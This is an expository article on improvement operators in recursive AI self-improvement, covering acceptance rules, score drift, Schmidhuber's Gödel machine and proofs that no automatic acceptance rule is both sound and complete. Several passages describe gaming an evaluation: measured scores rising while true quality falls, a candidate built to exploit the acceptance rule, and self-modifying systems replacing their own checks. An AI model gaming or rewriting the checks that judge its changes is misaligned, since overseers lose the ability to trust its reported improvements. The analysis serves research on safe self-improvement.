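# Reliable Improvement Operators in Recursive Self-Improvement

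## What an improvement operator is and what reliability requires

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system produces a better version of itself, which then produces a better version still. The system may edit its own code or instructions, retrain its own model, or build a separate system to replace it. In each case, the procedure that takes the current version and returns the next one is an improvement operator. It is reliable to the extent that there are good grounds for believing that each version it returns is better than the last.

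Writers on the subject usually start from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The argument assumes that the machine can tell a better design from a worse one, and that ability needs to be explained.

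Usage of the term "recursive self-improvement" varies. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even to cases where humans still do almost all the work of building the next system. The definition of an operator allows this, since a person may propose the changes, approve them, or do neither.

### The parts of the operator

An improvement operator maps the current version of a system, *s*, to a successor, *s′*. A version consists of the model weights, prompts, tools, stored memory, control code and anything else that lasts from one task to the next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement this way for agents built on large language models. Its operator takes the history of versions so far and a signal that the agent generates by running itself (transcripts, critiques, test results, suggested edits), then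 makes a change that lasts beyond the current task, so notes that are lost when the task ends do not count.

An improvement operator can be split into an improver, an acceptance rule and an adoption step. For example, a coding agent that repairs bugs in large repositories might have a tool that searches the files for a given string. Its logs show that many failed repairs involved searches that timed out. The improver, which may be the same language model under a different prompt, reads the logs and writes a new search tool that builds an index once and searches that instead. The acceptance rule runs the agent with the old tool (the incumbent) and with the new one (the candidate) on 100 stored repair tasks, and accepts the change if the candidate solves more of them. The adoption step replaces the old file with the new one, keeps a backup, and has the agent use the new tool starting with the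 next real request.

Papers divide the operator into slightly different parts. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a proposer and a gate, where the gate is a program that reads the incumbent and the candidate and must halt with a yes or a no. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses four stages: diagnosing a weakness, proposing a revision, evaluating it and implementing it. Diagnosis and proposal together make up the improver. Adoption, the implementing stage, can fail by itself. For example, if the index was complete in the test environment but is incomplete in the live one, the operator has installed something it never tested.

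### What "better" needs

Improvement is easy to define for a program with one fixed job. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, lists the obvious candidates: the same results in less time or memory, fewer errors, and closer approximations to the best answer. He points out that improvement is harder to define for general-purpose software, because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, and people can then dispute whether the new version is better.

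The indexed search tool shows how the dispute arises. It is fast, but it gives stale answers when files change after the agent builds the index. Suppose the agent's success rate rises from 60% to 70% on repositories that rarely change and falls from 60% to 20% on those that change constantly. If the stable repositories make up 90% of the work, the overall rate rises to 65%. At 80% of the work, it stays at 60%, and below that the new tool is worse. So "better" is undefined until someone specifies a standard of comparison (such as tasks solved, rather than cost or speed), a range of tasks with their weights, and a policy on trade-offs. A policy that forbids any loss would reject the new tool whatever the mix. It would also leave many pairs of versions unranked, because each version beats the other on some tasks.

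Yampolskiy suggests aiming for a higher degree of general intelligence, approximated by IQ tests suited to machines. But whoever designs the test must still choose the weights.

### True score and measured score

Even with a standard, usually nobody can compute how well a version meets it. The coding agent's true score is its success on all the requests users will ever send, including those that take hours, while its measured score is its result on 100 stored tasks with a time limit. Moser and colleagues write *J* for the true score and allow it to be uncomputable, because a program's quality may depend on behaviour of unbounded length. An acceptance rule has to finish and return a decision, so it uses a bounded substitute for *J*.

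Moser and colleagues construct a case in which the two scores move in opposite directions for a whole run. For example, with ten tasks, the starting agent solves all ten, but each just past the time limit, so its true score is 10 and its measured score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast on one more task and makes it fail outright on another. After five updates, the agent solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. The measured score has risen at every step, from 0 to 5, while the true score has fallen from 10 to 5, also at every step. This happens without any part of the system trying to cheat. The acceptance rule missed the loss because it counted only tasks solved within the time limit, and a later test with a longer limit would have exposed it.

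This construction does not show how often such drift happens in practice. For the empirical claim that the gap matters in real systems, Pu and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues in which the scores used for acceptance rose while correctness, as measured by an outside check, declined.

### The separate demands on reliability

Replacing *s* with *s′* is an improvement if *J*(*s′*) > *J*(*s*). An acceptance rule is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Neither property is useful on its own because, as Moser and colleagues note, a rule can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

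Both properties concern the acceptance rule, but even with a perfect rule, a system won't improve if its improver only renames variables. The operator must therefore also make progress, by finding improvements and adopting them.

Real rules make errors of both kinds, so it is more useful to measure how often they make each. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes the rule at each step by its false acceptance rate (how often it accepts a bad change) and its true positive rate (how often it accepts a good one). A sound rule has a false acceptance rate of zero, and a complete rule has a true positive rate of one. The share of adopted changes that are good also depends on how many of the improver's proposals are good. If 2% of its proposals are real improvements and the rule accepts half of those, then 1,000 proposals yield 10 good changes.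 If the rule also accepts 1% of the other 980, it lets in about 10 bad ones, so about half the changes it adopts are bad.

The last requirement is validity over many steps, which is where self-improvement differs most from ordinary software testing. If the operator has a 1% chance of accepting a harmful change at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of 100 steps without a harmful change is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%.

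| Chance of a harmful acceptance per step | Chance of 100 clean steps | Chance of 1,000 clean steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Making the rule ten times stricter allows only ten times as many steps. With any fixed error rate above zero, the chance of making no errors goes to zero as the run gets longer. An error rate that shrinks as the run goes on can avoid this. If it is 1% at the first step and a tenth of the previous value at each step after that, the total over an endless run stays below 1.2%. The error budgets in *SGM* (2025), a design for a "statistical Gödel machine", rest on the same fact about sums. But a rule that grows stricter at every step will tend to reject more good changes too, and an endless run of improvement requires the sum of the true positive rates to grow without limit.

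The table may overstate the danger of a harmful acceptance, which need not be fatal if the system keeps the old version and somebody notices the damage in time. Errors at different steps also may not be independent. If they all come from one flaw in the test suite, the system may run without errors for a long time or go wrong repeatedly, and the table describes neither case.

### A fixed operator or a rewritten one

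In some designs the operator stays the same throughout the run and only the part that does the tasks changes, while in others the system also rewrites the operator. Pu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent might add an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first, which changes how it does its tasks. It might instead change the rule that selects its training examples, so that later versions learn more from corrected mistakes of this kind. Or it might replace the procedure that generates these selection rules, swapping a simple adjustment based on failure counts for a search over several candidate rules. Only the last change meets their definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires the system to revise the mechanism behind its future updates and then use the revised mechanism. Even then, the acceptance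 criteria stay fixed and the agent cannot change them. A system can rewrite its improver without rewriting its acceptance rule, and the two changes carry quite different risks.

The line between improving the agent and improving the improver is less clear in practice than in the definitions. If the improver uses the file-search tool to read the agent's own code, improving the tool also improves the improver, even if nobody intended a meta-level change. Ren and colleagues describe the general case, in which the operator becomes part of what it operates on.

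Yampolskiy distinguishes recursively self-improving systems, which get better at getting better, from ordinary self-improving systems, which only get better. He would count engineering a faster kind of memory as recursive self-improvement, but not buying more memory. He also gives the example of a program that optimizes other programs for speed. Applied to its own source code, it might gain about 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. So rewriting the improver is not enough. The new improver has to produce better successors than the old one would have produced with the same resources, and only a direct comparison of the two can establish that.

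### Kinds of demonstration

A higher score is the weakest grounds for accepting a change. Suppose the agent solves 61 of the 100 stored tasks with the new tool and 58 with the old. If both versions had a 58% chance of solving each task, the new one would still lead by at least three tasks more than a third of the time. Statistical evidence is stronger because it bounds the probability that the rule accepts a change that does not help. The bound holds only under stated assumptions, chiefly that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the calculation accounts for every candidate tried.

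Proof is the strongest kind of evidence that a change is an improvement. The best-known design that requires it is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The approach still has advocates, including Amin, who argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* for systems whose changes to themselves must come with proofs. Proof is attractive over long runs because the risk of error does not accumulate as it does with weaker evidence. If the axioms are true, the thousandth theorem is as reliable as the first. Fallenstein and Soares have a similar goal in *Vingean Reflection*, where they ask that an agent reason reliably about its future versions even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is.

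A proof, however, requires someone to state what is to be proved in terms that the axioms cover. Present methods could prove that the indexed tool returns the same matches as the old one as long as no file has changed, but proving that it will satisfy more users would require axioms about users. Yampolskiy calls exhaustive search for provable improvements infeasible in practice, and reports Nivel and Thórisson's view that systems that program themselves have to proceed by experiment because nothing else is tractable.

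### Some logical vocabulary

A formal theory consists of a precise symbolic language, a set of axioms in that language and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is an example. A proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a rule. A simple program can therefore check any proof, even one that took a long time to find.

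A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Ordinary logic derives every statement from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory would prove that any change is an improvement. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, adding the axiom that the coding agent's index is never out of date to a theory of the agent need not create a contradiction, but the theory will then prove false statements about what the search tool returns.

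The word "sound" applies to both theories and acceptance rules. An acceptance rule is sound if it accepts a change only when there is a proof of improvement in a sound theory. If the theory is consistent but not sound, the same rule can accept a harmful change even if the proof of improvement is correct.

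## The Gödel machine: rewriting only after a proof

The Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber gave the full specification, which he revised until 2006. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

The machine runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, such as an algorithm that learns from rewards. The other, the improver, searches for a program, *switchprog*, that would carry out a rewrite, together with a proof that running it is worthwhile. The routine *check()* is the acceptance rule, and the machine adopts a rewrite by handing control to *switchprog*. The machine can rewrite all of this code.

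### The state and the goal

The machine runs once, from time step 1 to *T*. Its state *s* is a string of bits that holds everything in its memory, including a clock, the latest input from the environment, the latest output and the software *p*. At each step, the hardware uses a fixed rule to compute the next state from the current state and the current environment.

The goal is to maximize utility, which in the standard version is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

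*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

Here *t* is the current time, *r*(*t*) is the reward at that time and *Env* is the state of the environment. E is the average over the environment's possible responses, weighted by their probabilities. The machine doesn't need the exact probabilities, only a set of distributions that includes the right one. Schmidhuber also allows other utility functions, such as worst-case reward or reward per unit of time.

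The machine has only one life, so it cannot measure utility by trial and error. Schmidhuber points out that fully testing one behaviour's lifelong value would take the whole life, leaving no time to act on the result. A proof can establish in advance which behaviour has the higher utility.

### The axioms and the proof-building instructions

The initial software contains six kinds of axiom.

| Kind of axiom | What it describes | Example |
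|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the state changes from one step to the next | The instruction pointer rises by 1 unless there is a jump or an overflow |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the cost of computation and actions | A certain input pattern adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | The environment follows some computable probability distribution |
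| Uncertainty and string manipulation | Arithmetic, probability theory and operations on bit strings | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 |
| Initial state | The contents of memory at step 1, including the software | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for *u* above |

The initial state axioms let the machine reason about its own code. Software can contain a complete description of itself, although this may seem circular. Programs that print their own source code already do something similar.

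The machine keeps the proof it is working on as a list in memory. It can build a proof, and act on it, only through six instructions:

- *get-axiom(n)* adds the *n*th axiom to the list.
- *apply-rule(k, m, n)* applies inference rule *k* to theorems *m* and *n* and adds the result. If the rule does not apply, the attempt ends.
- *delete-theorem(m)* removes a theorem to free memory.
- *state2theorem(m, n)* reads bits *m* to *n* of the current state and adds their contents as a theorem.
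- *set-switchprog(m, n)* copies a piece of temporary storage into *switchprog*.
- *check()* tests whether the last theorem justifies running *switchprog*, and runs it if so.

These instructions can add only axioms, observations and whatever follows from them, so the machine does not have to verify a finished proof and only needs to read its last line.

The observations come from *state2theorem*, which lets the machine use what it has learned since it started. Sometimes the fastest way to learn a program's output is to run it and record the result. Each observation has a time label because the state keeps changing. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine calls the instruction at step 7,770,000 and gets a theorem about the state at step 7,775,555, because the reading takes 5,555 steps. The instruction has no effect if the bits would change while it was reading them.

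### The target theorem and the time label

The search ends when the machine proves a theorem of this form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

*u*[ *s*(*t*₁) with *switchbit* = 1, *Env*(*t*₁) ] > *u*[ *s*(*t*₁) with *switchbit* = 0, *Env*(*t*₁) ]

The *switchbit* is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at time *t*₁, the machine runs *switchprog*. If it is 0, the machine keeps running its current software, which continues to search for other rewrites. The inequality therefore means that switching at *t*₁ yields more utility than continuing to search.

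The time label *t*₁ is necessary because the value of a switch depends on when it happens. Schmidhuber describes an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and shops that close at 8.30. A proof that a rewrite sending the agent to the supermarket is worth making at 8 does not justify making it at 9. The machine also takes time to recognize a target theorem and prepare the switch, so the theorem has to be about a future time.

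When a proof technique calls *check()*, the routine first tests whether the last theorem has the right form. It then works out whether there is enough time to set *switchbit* before *t*₁. If not, it exits without doing anything. For example, if *t*₁ is 1,000,000, the clock reads 999,990 and the preparation takes 50 steps, the proof is correct but useless, and the machine needs another one with a later *t*₁. If there is enough time, *check()* sets *switchbit* to 1, waits until the clock has passed *t*₁ and hands control to *switchprog*. There is no other way to set the bit or start *switchprog*.

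### How the initial searcher finds proofs

Schmidhuber's initial searcher looks for a proof by testing proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs with the six instructions. Listing all proofs in order of length would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, whereas a short program can write a very long proof if the proof has a regular structure.

He calls the method Bias-Optimal Proof Search, or BIOPS. It adapts Universal Search, an earlier algorithm by Leonid Levin. Each proof technique *w* starts with a probability *P*(*w*). If the programming language has *K* instructions and *w* consists of *l* of them, *P*(*w*) can be 1/*K*^*l*, which favours short techniques. The search then goes through phases *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase *i*, it takes every *w* for which *P*(*w*) is at least 2^−*i* and does two things:

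1. Run *w* until it halts, produces an error or has used 2^*i* × *P*(*w*) steps.
2. Undo the changes that *w* made to temporary storage.

No technique is the beginning of another, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. Phase *i* therefore takes at most 2^*i* steps, and each technique gets a share of them in proportion to its probability.

Suppose that *P*(*w*) is 2^−20, or about one in a million, and that *w* needs 1,000 steps to prove a target theorem. It gets 512 steps in phase 29, which is too few, and 1,024 in phase 30, which is enough. By the end of phase 30, the search may have used about 2.1 billion steps to find a proof that *w* produces in 1,000.

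More generally, if *w* needs *f* steps, the search needs at most about 4*f*/*P*(*w*), plus the time for undoing changes. Schmidhuber's theorem about BIOPS expresses this as O(*f*(*k*)), where *k* measures the difficulty of the task. The O() notation describes how fast the running time grows and leaves out constant factors, including 1/*P*(*w*), which does not depend on *k*. But for a technique of 20 instructions in a language with 16, that factor is 16^20, or about 10^24. At a billion steps per second, 10^24 steps take more than 30 million years.

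Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite its searcher. Universal Search and Marcus Hutter's related methods have constants that Schmidhuber puts at far more than 10^1000, and because their search code is hardwired, they can never reduce these constants. A Gödel machine can, if it proves that a faster searcher is worth installing. However, the slow initial searcher has to find that first proof. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which theorems to add as axioms so that the initial searcher does not have to prove them from scratch. In *2006*, a survey of the field, Schmidhuber (2007) concedes that his universal methods do not yet lead to practical problem solvers, because the initial overhead may be large.

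In an optional extension, the searcher saves each proof technique that has worked and spends half of its time on techniques that begin with the most recent one. This can make the search much faster if the next proof resembles the last, and the slowdown is limited if it doesn't, because the other half of the time goes to techniques that start from scratch.

### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's Theorem 4.1 is meant to rule out greedy choices, in which the machine accepts the first rewrite with a proof and misses a larger gain. The theorem holds for any utility function that can be formalized, provided the axioms are consistent. If the machine runs *switchprog* because it has proved a target theorem, then doing so has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

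The proof compares the machine's two options at *t*₁, which are to run the current *switchprog* or to continue with *p*. If it continues, it keeps searching and will run any later *switchprog* for which it proves a target theorem. The utility of continuing therefore includes the value of every alternative the search would find, as well as any loss from waiting for it. By the target theorem, switching has higher utility than continuing. Schmidhuber argues that a consistent theory could not have proved this if switching were no better.

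For example, suppose the machine can expect 100 units of reward if it never changes. Rewrite A would raise this to 110 but would also delete the proof searcher. If the search would soon find rewrite B, worth 150, then continuing to search is worth almost 150, and the target theorem for A is false. A version of A that keeps the searcher would provide A's gain now and still allow the machine to switch to B later, so its target theorem may well be true.

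The optimality is "global" only relative to the initial searcher, the axioms and the utility function. Suppose rewrite C is worth 1,000, but the search would need longer than the machine's remaining life to find a proof that justifies it. Then C adds nothing to the value of continuing to search, and the machine can accept A, worth 110, and lose C for good. The theorem still holds, because switching to A was better than waiting. It also holds for a machine that never finds a target theorem and so never changes. An increase in utility also need not mean a new ability. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a proof of improvement under a utility function from a proof that an agent can solve a task that was beyond its resources.

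Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. Under this version, the machine makes any change that it can prove will do no harm, so some changes may not be improvements.

### An example: doubling the speed of a subroutine

A target theorem is easier to prove for some rewrites than for others. One of Schmidhuber's easy cases is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The proof only has to show which of the two utilities is higher, without calculating either.

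He gives no figures, so suppose the searcher calls the subroutine once every 1,000 steps, and each call takes 200 steps with the old version and 100 with the new one. If installing the new version takes 10,000 steps, the machine has saved that many steps after 100 calls. If it has a trillion steps left, the 10,000 spent on installation hardly matter.

A complete proof would need to establish four things:

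- The new subroutine returns the same results as the old one for every input.
- It takes half as many steps.
- The steps saved over the rest of the machine's life exceed the cost of installation.
- The machine can expect more reward if it has those extra steps.

The first three are questions about code and hardware. The last is harder, because if the searcher has nothing left to find, searching faster earns no extra reward and the strict inequality is false. The rewrite could give the saved steps to the part of the software that earns rewards, but then the axioms have to imply that more steps there mean more reward. Under the relaxed target theorem, the proof only has to show that the extra time does no harm.

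This rewrite also avoids a deeper problem, because the new searcher produces the same proofs as the old one, only sooner. If the new searcher accepted proofs that the old one would reject, the machine would have to show that theorems proved in the new way are true. Löb's theorem, which limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, is an obstacle to that.

Another of Schmidhuber's easy cases starts with Hutter's AIXI(t,l), a general method with a very long setup phase during which it earns no reward. If the axioms imply that pressing a lever earns the maximum reward, there is a short proof that the machine should stop the setup and press the lever. The proof is short because the axioms almost contain the answer. A target theorem would be much harder to prove in an environment that nobody can describe so fully.

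### One proof for all meta-levels

Schmidhuber holds that a system that improves its improver does not need a separate procedure to judge that improvement, or another to judge that procedure, because a single proof covers all these meta-levels. Utility is the sum of all future rewards, including those that result from later rewrites. If a new searcher would lead to worse rewrites later, this lowers the utility of switching to it, and the target theorem accounts for this loss.

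For this reason, the machine needs no protected part that stays the same. Schmidhuber gives examples of what it could rewrite:

- It could change how it divides time between searching for proofs and acting.
- It could add theorems to its axioms so that it no longer has to derive them.
- It could delete the proof searcher, if the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever.
- It could spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster hardware.
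- It could replace its utility function or its target theorem, but only if the replacement is better by the current utility function. This rules out switching to a false utility function that promises huge rewards.

This is more freedom than Pu and colleagues require for recursive self-improvement, since their definition leaves the acceptance criteria fixed.

A proof accounts for later changes only through their expected effect on reward, so it does not guarantee that each later change will have its own proof. The machine could replace *check()* with a quick statistical test if it proved that the test would lead to more reward on average, even counting the test's mistakes. Schmidhuber expects that in many cases the machine would keep searching for proofs and only speed up parts of the search. But proof's advantage over long runs is that errors do not add up from one rewrite to the next, and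 this lasts only while the machine still requires a proof for each rewrite.

Combining all the levels also makes the single proof harder to find. To prove that a new searcher is better, the machine has to prove something about rewrites that neither searcher has found yet. This is possible for the faster subroutine, because the old and new searchers will find the same rewrites. If the new searcher works differently, the proof would need an estimate of what it will find.

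### When consistency is enough

Theorem 4.1 assumes only that the axioms are consistent, yet it concludes that switching really is better. This does not always follow, because a consistent theory can prove false statements. It does follow when the comparison is a finite computation and the axioms correctly describe the machine and its environment.

For a machine with a fixed lifetime of a million steps, a finite number of possible inputs at each step and known probabilities for those inputs, all simple fractions, one could calculate both utilities exactly. This would mean following every possible sequence of inputs to the end, adding up the rewards and weighting each total by its probability. No real computer could finish this calculation, but it has a definite result, and the axioms allow a proof that works through it line by line. If the theory proved that switching is better when it is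 not, the line-by-line proof would show the opposite, and the theory would be inconsistent. A consistent theory can therefore prove the target theorem for this machine only if the theorem is true.

This argument depends on the axioms about the hardware, reward, environment and initial state being true. If they are false, the calculation is about some other machine or world. For example, the coding agent with the axiom that its index is never out of date would install the indexed search tool even where files constantly change. Axioms about remote mathematical matters, such as very large infinite sets, could be false without affecting a finite comparison, if they are consistent with the other axioms.

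If the machine's life has no fixed end, a consistent theory can still approve a harmful rewrite, even when the hardware and environment axioms are all true. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. It therefore remains consistent after adding the false axiom that it contains a contradiction. Suppose that a machine reasons with this extended theory and would earn another 10 units of reward by keeping its current software. A candidate *switchprog* would give up those 10 units and search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, with a reward of 1,000 for finding one. The theory proves that the search will succeed, so it also proves the target theorem. The machine switches, searches forever and earns nothing.

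With a lifetime of a million steps, the same theory could not lead to this mistake, because it would have to prove that the search succeeds within a million steps, and a finite check refutes that. If the lifetime is unlimited, the theory has to be sound, at least for statements of the form "this program eventually finishes."

Observations can also make a consistent theory inconsistent. If an environment axiom rules out a certain input and that input arrives anyway, *state2theorem* adds a theorem that contradicts the axiom. The target theorem for any *switchprog* then has a proof, and BIOPS may find a short one. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic settings avoid some of these problems, because an event with a predicted probability of 0.1% can occur without contradicting the prediction. But if the probabilities are badly wrong, the machine calculates the wrong utilities without producing a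 contradiction that would expose the error.

He suggests treating the hardware as probabilistic too, since any physical computer makes occasional errors. A theorem is then true only with a certain probability. Each rewrite in a long run therefore again carries a small chance of error, which proof was supposed to remove.

### The limits that Schmidhuber accepts

Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that even a machine with unlimited computing power will miss improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Schmidhuber adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem. A realistic machine will also miss improvements whose proofs take too much time or memory.

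Schmidhuber is less worried by Rice's theorem, according to which no program can decide any nontrivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. He argues that the theorem need not limit a machine to proving trivial improvements, because it concerns infinite domains, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events during its lifetime.

He also argues that people are no better off, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". This is not very convincing, because programmers seldom prove that a new version of their software is better. They test it and keep it if it seems to work.

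The Gödel machine can also use tests, though less directly. It could run an experiment, record the outcome with *state2theorem* and then prove that, given this outcome, a rewrite has higher expected utility. Schmidhuber makes a similar point when he answers the objection that formal proof has no place in an uncertain world. However, the proof relies on the environment axioms to link the experiment's outcome to future rewards, so it is only as reliable as the assumptions someone put into those axioms.

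### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, worked with Schmidhuber on an implementation, and they published papers about it in 2011 and 2012. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he described their progress. He had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and change its own source code, its variables and the list of procedures it is currently running. A program can interrupt itself to do this about 50 million times per second on an ordinary desktop computer. Steunebrink believed that the technical problem of letting a system inspect itself at any time had been solved.

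Earlier work on self-inspecting programs imagined an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the next. Steunebrink objected that such a tower leaves no well-founded account of what the whole machine does, so Sleight uses one interpreter and a stack of saved states, which imitates the tower but still has simple rules. This matters for the proofs because a Gödel machine's hardware axioms have to describe exactly those rules.

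The Gödel machine was still unfinished. Steunebrink was working on how to encode the system's rules in a program that the system runs, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work. They are usually built to reason about something that stays the same while they run, but a Gödel machine's prover would have to reason about a system that includes the running prover. He was not optimistic that anyone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for it to improve itself. He was also working on a system that would grow under human supervision.

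Theorem provers have improved much since then. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), which despite its name is not about a Gödel machine, describes language models that write complete proofs that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify immediately. It also reports that another system, Seed-Prover, reached medal-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This progress weakens the objection that automated theorem proving is too hard, which Schmidhuber was already answering in 2006. But these systems prove statements that are already in formal language. Before a prover could work on a self-rewrite, someone would have to write axioms for the software, the environment and the goal.

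Nobody appears to have built a system in 2025 or 2026 that accepts its own rewrites by proving a target theorem. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that practical systems have replaced Schmidhuber's proof requirement with statistical approximations. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the Darwin and Huxley Gödel machines, which modify themselves but judge changes by their results. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. The nearest candidate may be *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), which combines self-modification with Lean, but verifying an agent's mathematical proofs does not prove that a change to the agent is an improvement.

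*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the change of approach to the difficulty of proving increased utility for learning systems that people evaluate through noisy observations. For a language model, the initial state axioms would be easy to write, since they only list the values of its weights. But no known method of proof comes close to deriving from billions of such values how much reward the model will earn on tasks it has not yet seen.

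## What no automatic acceptance rule can guarantee

The Gödel machine rejects any improvement it cannot prove. A better acceptance rule would accept every improvement and nothing else. Moser and colleagues prove that no program can do this if it must always reach a decision and work for every possible candidate. They provide their main proofs in Lean, so a computer can check them.

### A candidate that does the opposite

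In this model, each version of the system is a program, which may run forever on some inputs. The acceptance rule *V* is also a program, but it always halts with a decision on whether the candidate *q* should replace the incumbent *p*.

The main theorem uses a very simple true score *J*. *J*(*p*) is 1 if *p*, given the input 0, eventually halts and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. For the coding agent, a score of 1 could mean that the agent repairs one particular bug, however long it takes.

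For any rule *V*, the following steps produce a candidate that *V* gets wrong:

1. Choose an incumbent *p* that outputs 0, so that *J*(*p*) = 0.
2. Write a candidate *q* that runs *V* on *p* and on *q* itself. If *V* accepts, *q* outputs 0. If *V* rejects, *q* outputs 1.
3. Suppose *V* accepts *q*. Then *J*(*q*) = 0, so *V* has accepted a change that is not an improvement, and it is not sound.
4. Suppose *V* rejects *q*. Then *J*(*q*) = 1, so *V* has rejected an improvement, and it is not complete.

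Since *V* always halts, it must either accept or reject *q*, and both decisions are wrong.

In step 2, *q* has to give *V* its own source code. This is possible by Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem, which shows that for any mechanical method of turning one program into another, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Here the method turns a program *e* into one that runs *V* on *p* and *e* and then does the opposite of what *V* decides. The theorem therefore supplies a *q* that does the opposite of what *V* decides about *q*. In practice, *q* can store a template of its code with one blank and produce its complete source code by filling the blank with a quoted copy of the template.

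The same argument works for any score that depends on what a program computes, not on how it is written, as long as some programs score higher than others. Such scores include the success rate on a range of tasks and the expected reward in an environment. The argument doesn't apply if "better" means "shorter source code", because a rule can count the characters. The argument also covers a team of agents that propose and review changes, because one program can simulate the team.

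### What this adds to Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a general test for any property of what programs compute, such as "outputs 1 on input 0", if some programs have the property and others lack it. Once the incumbent is fixed, "scores higher than the incumbent" is such a property, so no automatic acceptance rule is both sound and complete. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the theorem and adds that such limits constrain recursive self-improvement without making it impossible.

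Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their additions include the candidate *q*, which is good if rejected and bad if accepted. They regard it as a formal counterpart of gaming an evaluation, because *q* uses the acceptance rule to decide how to behave. The comparison is loose, since gaming a test usually means trying to pass it, whereas *q* is built only to make the rule's decision wrong.

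The result also extends from judging candidates to searching for them. A system does not need to judge every candidate correctly if it can find one improvement whenever its improver proposes any. Suppose a searcher *S* can read the improver's code. *S* must return an improvement if the improver's list of proposals contains one, and otherwise report that it found nothing.

One can make *S* fail by writing an improver whose first proposal, *q*, runs *S* on that same improver. All the other proposals are copies of *p*, which scores 0. If *S* returns *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no better than *p*. Otherwise, *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement, but *S* has either returned a copy of *p* or reported that it found nothing. This construction uses a different improver for each searcher, so a searcher might still work well with the improver that a particular system uses.

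### Random, secret and changing rules

A rule that flips coins also cannot be right with probability at least 2/3 for every incumbent and candidate. If it could, an ordinary program could simulate the rule on every possible sequence of coin flips (1,024 sequences for ten flips) and accept if at least half of the total probability leads to acceptance. That program would be sound and complete, which is impossible. This does not rule out a rule that judges 99% of the candidates an improver actually proposes correctly. Rules based on statistical evidence aim for guarantees of that kind.

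Keeping the rule secret makes *q* harder to write, because *q* contains the code of *V*. However, *q* exists even if nobody finds it, so a guarantee for all candidates would still be false. Secrecy also tends to weaken, since every decision to accept or reject a change gives the improver some information about the rule. A rule that remembers earlier decisions has the same problem, because for each possible state of its memory, there is a candidate that it gets wrong in that state.

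The theorems do not apply to a rule that consults a person, because the model only covers programs. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on judgements from outside the system. Those judgements could still be wrong.

### Why a rule that requires proof misses improvements

A rule that accepts a change only when a sound theory proves it is an improvement will never accept a false improvement, but it cannot accept every real one. Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many.

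A program could list every pair (*p*, *q*) that the rule accepts by trying all pairs with all possible proofs. But no program can list every pair in which *q* is better than *p*, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

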